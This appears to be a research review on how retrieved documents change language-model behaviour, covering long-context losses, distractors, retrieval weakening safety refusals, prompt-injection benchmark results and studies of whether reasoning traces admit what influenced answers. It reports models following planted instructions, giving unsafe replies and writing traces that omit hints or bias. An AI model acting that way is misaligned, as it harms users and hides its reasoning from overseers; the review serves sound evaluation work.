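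*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes a training method that makes the model use a long prompt. The method turns a hard mathematics problem into a story and scatters the pieces through a long irrelevant document, so the model has to find them all before it can solve the problem.

### Does length do harm by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a long prompt hurts a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs. "Retrieval" in the title means finding text within the prompt rather than searching a collection. They put the information needed for each task at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and essays by Paul Graham in between. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In separate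 runs, the model had to copy the information and the question word for word.

With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same share as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9 to 85 percentage points across their tests. The largest is Llama's fall from 96% to 11% on adding numbers. Their detailed results also include losses below this range, such as 12.3 points for Llama on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens. Copying wasn't always perfect either, and Llama's score for exact copying fell by 17 points on adding numbers. Because the copying was tested in separate runs, it shows that the model could find the information but doesn't show that it did so when it answered.

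The essays might also have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, Llama and Mistral-7B still lost between 7 and 48 points, depending on the task. When the researchers moved the spaces to the start of the prompt, so that the information was right next to the question, the models lost between 7 and 20 points. Finally, the researchers masked the filler, which blocked all attention to it but kept the position numbers of the other tokens, so the question was still far from the information. The models lost between 7.9 and 50 points.

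Larger models did better in the test with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost no more than 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. The results for Claude are unreliable because two tasks have identical rows of figures.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that masking isolates the effect of length, because masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that a model never encounters in training. Liu hid a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words, and asked the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B for the code. The model answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time when it could attend to the filler, but only 48% to 54% when the filler was masked.

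Blank spaces also lowered accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked, and 36.0% with blank spaces.

These results weaken the case that length alone caused the losses. They leave open whether length harms reasoning, because looking up a code requires no reasoning and Liu didn't test multiple-choice questions with more than about 4,000 tokens of visible filler. The Shakespeare extract, which was ordinary visible text, did lower accuracy on hard problems. Length may do little harm when a model only has to find a fact and more when it has to work something out.

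The drop in scores also depends on how the useful text is spread out. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analysed 6,550 questions and compared fairly short inputs with fairly long ones for the same task. Longer inputs lowered scores by 1.2 points on questions that needed little reasoning and by 1.8 points on those that needed more, but chance could explain the difference between these two drops. There was clearer evidence that length lowers scores more when the model needs a large part of the text or has to combine scattered passages.

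### Reciting the evidence first

A developer can avoid some of these losses without knowing their exact cause. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant passages, then started a new prompt containing only those passages and the question. On school mathematics problems accompanied by 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a test of finding the answer among many documents.

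Mistral also improved, from 70.6% to 76.2%, when there were no essays to remove, so part of the gain seems to come from restating the problem rather than from shortening the prompt.

The method fails if the model copies the wrong passages. Du and colleagues acknowledge that smaller open models did worse with it on the many-document test because they failed to find the right documents. If the shop's assistant didn't copy the exceptions procedure, it would answer as if the search had missed it.

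### Text that competes with the evidence

In Liu's tests, the most harmful text was a sentence that gave a different code for the same item. The formula for attention explains why such a sentence could matter more than thousands of neutral words. If the evidence were a single token with score s, and the other tokens had scores s₁, s₂ and so on, an attention head would give the evidence the weight

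a = eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

Suppose the evidence has a score of 8 and each of 1,000 filler tokens has a score of 0. The evidence then gets a weight of 2,981 / 3,981, or about 0.75. Adding one rival token with a score of 8 lowers this to 0.43, a larger drop than all the filler caused.

Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right code only 11% to 21% of the time when given 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of text that included such rivals. Across five small models, the attention remaining on the evidence predicted errors much better than length did. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this is a correlation. In shorter prompts, sentences with the same form that described other items did little harm.

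Irrelevant details seem to do more damage when the model has to reason. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each of 60 graduate economics problems. The passages looked relevant but didn't change the correct answers. Across 38 models, accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. The models also rated the altered problems as easier, much as Qwen3-32B became more confident with Shakespeare in its prompt. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the loss from the added passages. The experiment didn't test obviously unrelated passages of the same length, so it can't separate the effect of misleading content from that of extra text.

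The harm grows with the number of irrelevant statements. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) measured this effect with mathematics problems. On problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. Errors increased faster on problems that needed more steps.

Reasoning for longer doesn't reliably stop a model from being misled by irrelevant details that seem relevant. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes traces in which models considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and got the question wrong. A model can quickly dismiss plainly unrelated text, such as a passage of Shakespeare, but it may try to use a plausible detail in its answer.

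Extra text lowers the scores of some of the newest models only slightly. *VELD-QA* (2026) gave models either only the needed pages of a long document or the top three pages from a search. When those three included every needed page, GPT-6 Astra and several Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the needed pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

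### Does the order of the documents matter?

Models favour the first or last of two conflicting passages, and they often make less use of text in the middle of the prompt, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced this pattern with two older models, Llama 2 and MPT. They were most accurate when the document with the answer came right before the question and least accurate when it was in the middle. Random documents did no harm when the answer was next to the question, while distracting documents lowered accuracy in every position. However, a random document on its own can make newer models decline to answer.

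Newer models may not have the same pattern. *BERAG* (2026) tested two generations of a model that reads images and text on the same 256 questions, with the useful document at different places in a list of 20. The older Qwen2-VL did badly when that document was between fifth and twelfth. Qwen3-VL did better overall, but still did much better when the document was in the first four places than when it was later in the list.

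Such small tests can hide or exaggerate an effect, as *Lost in the Evidence?* (Gabín, Pérez and Parapar, 2026) found when it repeated earlier experiments on document order. Suppose that moving a document changes whether the model answers correctly on 20% of questions, but helps as often as it hurts. With 50 questions, accuracy at the two positions could differ by 12 percentage points by chance, while with 1,000 questions a gap of more than 3 points would be unusual.

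Their solution was to draw many subsets of different sizes from a large set of questions and find the size at which the trend became stable. When they also replaced hand-placed answers with real search results, the effects of the order and amount of text depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search. The best order in a published test may therefore not be the best for the shop's help pages.

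## Does retrieved text change which requests a model will carry out?

Adding documents to the prompt leads models to answer some harmful questions they would otherwise refuse. The effect is largest when the documents contain the harmful answer. Harmless documents on the same topic have this effect on some models but not others, and unrelated documents usually make models refuse more often. Models can also repeat the slant of retrieved text or follow instructions in it.

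### Harmful answers with harmless documents

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly using questions without documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models still refuse when they are also given retrieved text. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the main test with documents, they told the models to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each reply was unsafe.

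Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe replies when given retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those replies covered all 16 risk categories instead of 7.

Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. An and colleagues had two models check the retrieved text, and 94.7% of the five-paragraph sets passed as safe. The table shows how often some of the tested models gave an unsafe reply.

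| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents were far more likely to lead to an unsafe reply, but they were rare. Safe documents accompanied 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies.

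An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it wrote a misleading speech in favour of climate change denial, using a document about why people deny climate change and how to answer them. In other cases it added harmful details from its parametric knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents.

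Safety training may not carry over because summarising documents is a different task from the ones in that training. The experiment can't confirm this, because adding the documents also meant changing the instruction, and either change could have weakened the refusals. A single paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour, and adding more paragraphs tended to produce more unsafe replies.

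Gemma-7B looks safe in the table mainly because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it answered 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.8% of the same questions correctly, so something other than poor document use better explains its low rate of unsafe replies.

Retrieved documents can also make an attack fail. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when the prompt contained no documents. Most of these strings stopped working once the prompt included retrieved paragraphs. A safety test without documents can therefore overstate some risks and miss others.

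### Does the answer have to be in the documents?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effect of harmful information from the effect of a harmful topic. They used 346 harmful questions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers appear somewhere in Wikipedia. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters received each question in four conditions:

- No documents: the prompt contains only the question.
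- With the answer: one of the documents contains the harmful information.
- On topic: the documents concern the same subject, but the one with the answer is missing.
- Random: the documents are about safe, unrelated subjects.

A reply counted as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it. All five models gave unsafe replies most often when the documents contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random. Unrelated text didn't weaken the refusals here, although it can shorten a model's reasoning.

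With on-topic documents, the rate of unsafe replies for Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B was close to the rate without documents, or lower. Phi-4-14B's rate rose slightly but stayed very low. Only Qwen-2.5-7B had a clear increase. In one case, it refused to answer a question about a weapon without documents. With on-topic documents, its reply noted that they lacked the information, then answered anyway from what it had learned in training. With random documents, its reply noted the same lack but gave no answer.

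Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured accuracy separately. The next table shows how often a reply contained the answer from Wikipedia, whether or not the judges considered the reply unsafe.

| Model | No documents | With the answer | On topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
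| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The rates of unsafe replies were lower than these figures because the judges rated some accurate replies safe. Many of those replies described historical events or non-violent crimes, and others included a note that the information was for education only. Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the judges should have flagged some of these replies.

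On-topic documents clearly raised Qwen's rate of unsafe replies, but its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, or about five questions. The documents seem to have made Qwen more willing to give harmful advice without making it much more likely to give the specific answer in Wikipedia. Some of that advice may have been wrong, and some may have been correct but different from the reference answer.

These results narrow the claim that safe documents make safe models unsafe. When a question asks for dangerous information, the main risk is that a document contains it. Harmless documents on the same topic are also a risk in some models, but Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the Llama-3-8B model that An and colleagues tested, didn't show this effect.

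Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. An and colleagues classed a document as unsafe only if both of their judges flagged it, so some "safe" documents may have contained part of an answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* removes the document with the answer from its on-topic condition. It also leaves out requests to write harmful content, such as the speech promoting climate change denial. A model needs no dangerous facts to write that speech, so harmless documents might still make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

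The benchmark only partly supports another of An and colleagues' conclusions, that the safest model without documents would also be the safest with them. Phi-4 was the safest in both situations, but Qwen, the third safest without documents, was the least safe when given on-topic documents or the answer. A developer who ranked these models by ordinary safety tests would have placed Qwen too high.

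The researchers ran each question only once, on fairly small models. They left out commercial models because asking these questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The three judges also agreed only moderately with one another, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the exact rate for any model.

### Refusing on principle and failing to find the answer

A model can refuse to answer a harmful question because the question is harmful or because the documents don't contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model sort the refusals by the reason given, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 85% of the time. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones.

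Phi-4 responded to one question about causing fatal accidents differently when it was given documents. Without documents, it declined to discuss harmful activities and suggested contacting the authorities. With random documents, it said that the documents were about gardening and contained no information on the subject. Neither reply is dangerous, but only in the first did Phi-4 tell the user that the request was unacceptable.

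A model that refuses because it lacks information may also start answering once the search finds the right page. Ministral-3-8B gave the Wikipedia answer to 0.9% of the harmful questions when it was given random documents and to 90.7% when the documents contained the answer. Models trained to follow instructions also declined harmless trivia questions when their only document was irrelevant, so a refusal under those conditions is little evidence that a model is safe. To test whether a model refuses because a question is harmful, a developer has to give it documents that contain the answer.

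A reply that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. Many replies in the benchmark acknowledged the danger and gave safety advice instead. For example, when asked how to intercept network traffic, Phi-4 explained how to protect a network. A test that counted only refusals would score this reply as a failure.

### Does the slant of a source pass into the answer?

A document can be accurate and harmless but favour one side through its wording and emphasis. If the shop's search returned a manufacturer's brochure, the assistant might describe a lamp in the brochure's flattering terms. It is harder to measure whether a model adopts such a slant than whether it repeats a false fact.

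Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, using about 1,100 research articles on COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health regulators hadn't approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed accepted medical standards. The researchers used software to find pairs of words that often occurred near each other, and then sets of those pairs that tended to appear in the same articles. An expert read the most typical articles and described the outlook they shared. This produced six groups of five articles, and three of the groups favoured the disputed treatments.

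Four models then answered questions related to each group, with and without passages from its articles. To measure the passages' influence, the researchers converted the answers and articles into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Averaged over the models, the similarity rose with retrieval for five of the six groups and stayed at 0.78 for the other. For articles endorsing hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs, it rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

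Salari and colleagues conclude that the models' answers align with the ideology of the retrieved texts. But the prompts alone could have produced much of the increase in alignment. They told the models to use only the retrieved texts when documents were provided, and to draw on their own knowledge otherwise. A model that followed these instructions would write something closer to the retrieved texts even if it had no tendency to adopt their views.

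The similarity score also can't distinguish a shared opinion from a shared subject. The largest average increase, from 0.73 to 0.83, was for articles about the pandemic's effects on mental health, which aren't obviously ideological. In one example from the study, Gemini 2.0 wrote without documents that hydroxychloroquine combined with azithromycin was not an effective treatment. When the researchers told it to reflect a described ideology, still without documents, it wrote that the combination could be effective. Yet under the second prompt, its answers were on average less similar to all three groups of articles favouring the disputed treatments. For the group that endorsed hydroxychloroquine, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.75. These averages cover many answers, but if most of them changed as this one did, a measure of slant should have risen.

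A follow-up study, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), used the same articles to test two settings that a developer controls. One was temperature, which determines how often the software picks less probable tokens. The similarity was usually lowest at the lowest temperature, but the differences were small. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest scores, which stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 at every temperature when its prompt included both the documents and a description of their slant.

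The other, an instruction to stay strictly neutral, lowered the similarity for GPT-4o-mini, more in word choice than in meaning. But a developer would already have to know the slant to use that prompt, because it includes a description of the ideology, its typical vocabulary and example texts.

Salari and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores may not be enough and that people may need to assess the answers. They also warn that research on COVID-19 treatments from 2020 to 2022, a time of urgency and political conflict, may not represent other subjects. For a stronger test, researchers could give the model the same question and instruction, with articles either for or against a treatment, and have people rate the answers without knowing which articles it had received.

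### When a document contains instructions

Retrieved documents can contain instructions, and a model may follow them even though neither the developer nor the user wrote them. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Developers can label the retrieved text in the prompt and train the model not to obey it, but nothing in the network enforces a boundary between data and commands. The consequences are more serious for an agent that can read private data and take actions than for a model that only writes answers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved.

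Some models have become very resistant to known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, includes results from the security company Gray Swan, whose benchmark has 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions, set in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases when given one attempt and in 1.0% when given 15. For most other developers' models, the figure after 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

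Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports a test with an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained this attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table compares the two tests for models with thinking switched on.

| Model | Known attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Trained attacker: scenarios with a success |
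|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted known attacks much better than Fable 5 but did hardly any better against the trained attacker. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the known attacks but better against the trained attacker, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. The trained-attacker test is deliberately harsher than most real attacks, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the same scenarios or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Adding a detector for injected instructions cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 to 2.05% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios.

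Resisting instructions in documents is also different from refusing a harmful user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But it also reports that, when acting as an agent, the model refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

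## Does the written reasoning show what the context did?

A reasoning trace often mentions the text that influenced the answer, but a document may also shape the trace without being mentioned in it. How often this happens depends on the model, the kind of text and where the text appears in the prompt. Researchers use the term "trace faithfulness" for how far a trace reflects what produced the answer.

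### The hint test

Most measurements of trace faithfulness use a hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cue's answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the cue.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known version of this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

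Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models switched to the answer in a written hint 10,276 times, and a judge model classified 69.7% of the traces in those cases as acknowledging reliance on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. Such a percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hints and the scoring rule.

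The scoring rule matters even within Young's study. A second method searched each trace for telltale words, such as "professor", then passed the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Judge: trace relies on it | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question metadata includes this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
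| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method counted almost every trace influenced by the professor hint as faithful, but the judge accepted only about half. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as independent reasoning.

Final answers mention the hint much less often than traces do, so someone who can read only the answers would miss most of the influence visible in the traces. In a rougher, keyword-only count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of influenced cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

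### From planted hints to documents

A planted hint is a rough stand-in for a retrieved document. It names an answer without giving reasons, while a help page supplies facts that the model has to apply. A model can adopt "the answer is B" without mentioning the hint, but it can hardly compare 40 days with a 30-day limit without mentioning the limit.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested this difference in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a made-up clinical finding that supported a wrong option or a claim that the wrong option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the model mentioned the sentence. The table gives the results for the visible response, and its first column covers all the questions.

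| Model and false sentence | Chose the wrong option it favoured | Response didn't mention it | Share of those silent responses that chose the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, finding | 63% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, assertion | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b, finding | 43% | 54% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertion | 62% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, finding | 21% | 52% | 2% |
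| GPT-5.4, assertion | 49% | 87% | 61% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all responses that chose the false option without mentioning the sentence. This share was 53% to 67% for assertions but only 1% to 8% for findings. Responses that use a false finding usually include it as a reason, while those that ignore it have no need to repeat it. In the two models with visible traces, the traces mentioned the sentence far more often than the responses did. gpt-oss-120b's traces left it out in only 2% to 6% of cases.

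These sentences were still in the user's message, right after the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) moved the same text into a tool's output, where an agent would normally find retrieved documents. The text revealed a user preference, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. It was either a summary or raw material such as emails, Slack messages and personal notes. One task concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

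When the preference came from a tool, the written reasoning of all 15 open models was less likely to include a decision to tailor the answer. Among answers that matched the preference, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In every model, such statements were also less common with raw material than with summaries, including when the researchers compared pairs of texts that models had rated about equally clear.

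Part of the gap may be coincidence. The preferences favoured each side equally often, so an answer that ignored the preference could still match it. If models ignore tool output more often, a larger share of their matching answers there are accidental, and in those cases there is no decision to follow the preference for the trace to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, but a model that was undecided in one run may pick a side by chance in the next.

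They also instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because the traces became less open about preferences in the user's message, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

Context may influence a model before its written reasoning begins. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models sources with valid or impossible statistics. With thinking on or off, the impossible statistics influenced Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B almost exactly as much as the valid ones, so reasoning at length didn't lead the models to check the numbers. The apparent quality of a source's methods did affect the models.

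Tests with documents from a real search tend to check only whether the reasoning considers the retrieved text, which is easier. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a judge model decides this by reading the text and the trace. This method can detect a model that ignores its search results, but not a document that changed the answer without appearing in the trace, because the judge never sees what the model would have done without the document.

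### Moving a trace into a prompt without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to find influence that a trace doesn't mention. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B and exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then applied a procedure called transplant resampling:

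1. Cut the trace after its first sentence.
2. Place that sentence after the same question in a prompt without the hint, as if the model had just written it.
3. Have the model continue 100 times, and count how often it reaches the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The new prompt has no hint, so the hint can influence the answer only through the transplanted sentences. The hinted answer usually became more frequent gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step the model chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider, and the hint shifts many of those choices slightly. The word "Wait", a sign of rechecking, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. Long stretches of Shakespeare had a similar effect, so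 a drop in rechecking could come from either one.

Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the procedure on 40 medical traces that didn't mention the false sentence. The wrong answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the trace when the sentence was a made-up finding, and almost three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. A false fact seems to affect the premises the model reasons from, while a suggested answer seems to have more effect when the model chooses its conclusion.

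The shape of these curves is weaker evidence than the procedure. Any trace that ends in a wrong answer will probably push the model towards that answer, even if no hint caused the mistake. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matching traces written without a hint, so the late rise may only reflect when models normally commit to an answer.

Macar and colleagues also studied a document's influence by having Qwen3-8B read résumés and decide whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the candidate's name, to suggest a different ethnicity and gender, and generated 500 traces for each version. Models almost never mention such a bias in their traces. But changing the name affected how often certain sentences appeared, such as a remark that the candidate's last job was more senior. Using a statistical model, they estimated that these sentences accounted for 77.5% of the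 name's effect on the decision, averaged over eight résumés, although the result was significant in only five. A single trace could look like a fair assessment, and the bias became visible only when the researchers compared hundreds of them.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Hint tests need someone to plant a hint and know what to look for. Jia and colleagues propose three properties that don't depend on a particular hint. Here P is the whole prompt, including any documents, C is the trace and A is the answer:

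- Sufficiency: the trace settles the answer, so H(A|C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 0 bits if the trace leaves no doubt and 1 bit if both remain equally likely.
- Completeness: once someone has read the trace, the prompt tells them almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P;A|C) is close to 0. This quantity is H(A|C) − H(A|P,C), the uncertainty that reading the prompt would remove.
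- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose half of the prompts contain a returns policy with a 30-day limit, and the other half contain a policy with a 60-day limit. The customer asks on day 40, so the correct answer is "refuse" under the first policy and "accept" under the second. Three imaginary assistants show how an assistant can have one of the properties without another.

| What the assistant does | Uncertainty left by the trace | Information the prompt adds | Would editing the trace change the answer? |
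|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the limit and the right conclusion, but takes its answer directly from the policy | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| Always writes "I compared the days with the limit" and answers correctly, but would follow a false limit inserted in the trace | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| Always writes "I cannot tell" and picks an answer at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |

The first trace is sufficient and complete but not necessary. It would satisfy any reader, although the assistant didn't use it. The second is necessary but neither sufficient nor complete. The third is complete only because the prompt has no effect on the answer.

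Completeness is measured over all of P, so it can't identify which document influenced the answer. A developer could examine the documents alone by holding the question Q fixed and estimating I(D;A|Q,C), where D is the set of retrieved documents.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, so Jia and colleagues approximate them. For sufficiency, a separate model reads only the trace and predicts the answer. For the other two, they block the answer's attention to the prompt or to the trace, or they measure how much small changes in each affect the answer. Blocking attention to the prompt may not remove all of its influence, because the hidden states of the trace's tokens can still carry information from the prompt that the words don't express. Transplant resampling avoids this problem by moving only the words.

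To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four judge models found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the entropy and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The measure of necessity based on blocking the trace gave the opposite ranking, because blocking changed Qwen3-8B's answers less.

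Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable on its own. Alternatively, the comparison may be unsuitable, because a model can depend heavily on its trace and still leave out the hint. With only two models, a measure also has an even chance of ranking them in the expected order by luck.

### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave something out. In their view, a trace that omits the hint can still describe reasoning the model used.

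Researchers first ran an ordinary hint test on three small models, and the test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so those traces had contributed to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 traces. They take the increase as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for brevity, but the chance rises with k even if mentions are rare. If each trace mentions the hint with probability p, the chance for k traces is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a p of only 0.13 gives 89% for 16 traces. At that p, a developer who read one trace would miss the hint 87% of the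 time. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention in the small models.

Their best evidence separates the two paths from prompt to answer. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer for a given combination of the two:

direct effect = p(with hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

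A hint can affect the answer indirectly, by changing the trace from the one the model wrote without the hint, or directly. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the hinted traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was often about as large. Metadata hints, which state the answer, worked mostly directly, while black squares worked mostly through the trace.

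Zaman and Srivastava are right that an unmentioned hint doesn't make the whole trace a fabrication. But if a trace omits the effect of an outdated policy on a decision, a developer looking for that effect will not find it there, whether the trace is incomplete or deceptive. Their automatic judge found only 31% of the mentions of hints, but the other tests gave similar results when they excluded every trace containing hint-related words.

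### When the answer depends on the trace

A trace can explain an answer only if the answer depends on it, and this dependence seems to grow with difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Changing a number or an operation in that step led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, but in 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Across 29 subjects in a multiple-choice exam, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

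Jia and Mu conclude that the trace is "decorative" on easy tasks. This slightly overstates the result. The experiment shows that the model didn't depend on the one altered step, but the model wrote new reasoning after that step and may have silently corrected it there. The pattern also differed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a model trained on reasoning, which followed the altered step in 5.1% of cases on school mathematics, 2.7% on the exam and 16.8% on a collection of harder tasks.

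Text inserted into a model's reasoning trace can override very consistent behavior. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included an expected element in more than 99% of their ordinary responses. After the researchers added a hint to the trace against including it, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time.

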